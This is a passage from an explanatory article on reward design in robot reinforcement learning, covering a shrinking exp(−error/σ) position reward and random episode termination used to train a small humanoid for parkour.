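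Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues recognised the flattening in their position reward, exp(−error/σ). If σ is small, a distant robot gets almost no reward for coming closer, and if σ is large, it gains little from closing the last few centimetres. They therefore made σ shrink in steps as the gripper approaches its target. But each time σ shrinks, the reward drops too. A gripper 10 centimetres away earns 51 per cent of the maximum position reward, while one 3.2 centimetres away, the trained policy's average error, earns only 28 per cent. With these values, a robot that can't get within about 1.7 centimetres would earn more by stopping 10 centimetres away. Most of the trained robots came closer anyway, ending 2 to 6 centimetres from the target. The researchers acknowledge that the reward doesn't always rise as the error falls, and suggest varying σ smoothly.

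### Ending a fall at random

Random termination can also give a robot time to recover from a stumble. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 90-centimetre humanoid to climb stairs, cross stepping stones and vault over boxes. When its body tilts more than 63 degrees from upright, the program ends the episode with a probability of 0.01 at each step. This gives the robot an average of 100 steps, or two seconds at 50 steps a second, to regain its balance. Unlike Constraints as Terminations, this rule actually ends the episode, and it does not scale the current step's reward.

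If the program ended every episode at 63 degrees, the robot could not learn to recover from larger angles, because it would never experience such a recovery. With the random rule, future rewards count slightly less while the robot is past 63 degrees, because each further step is scaled by 0.99γ instead of γ. For the stumble from the first section, recovering is worth 12.7 if nothing can end the episode. If the robot is past 63 degrees for all 20 steps of the recovery, it is worth about 6.9, which is still clearly better than the zero that follows a termination.

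The rule also weakens the incentive to fall when rewards are negative, because the losses continue after the robot tips over. If the beginner from the running example keeps losing 0.2 a step after tipping over, its expected return from then on is −10. Staying up has an expected return of −20, so tipping over is still better, but by about half as much as when a fall ends the episode immediately.

A robot can still avoid those losses by dropping onto its torso, because a force of more than 1 newton there immediately ends the episode for 90 per cent of the simulated robots. The other 10 per cent, which the program reselects every 200 steps, continue despite torso contacts and violent impacts. An episode also ends if a joint turns faster than 50 radians a second, but Chen and colleagues treat this as a time-out, so spinning a joint doesn't help a robot avoid expected losses.
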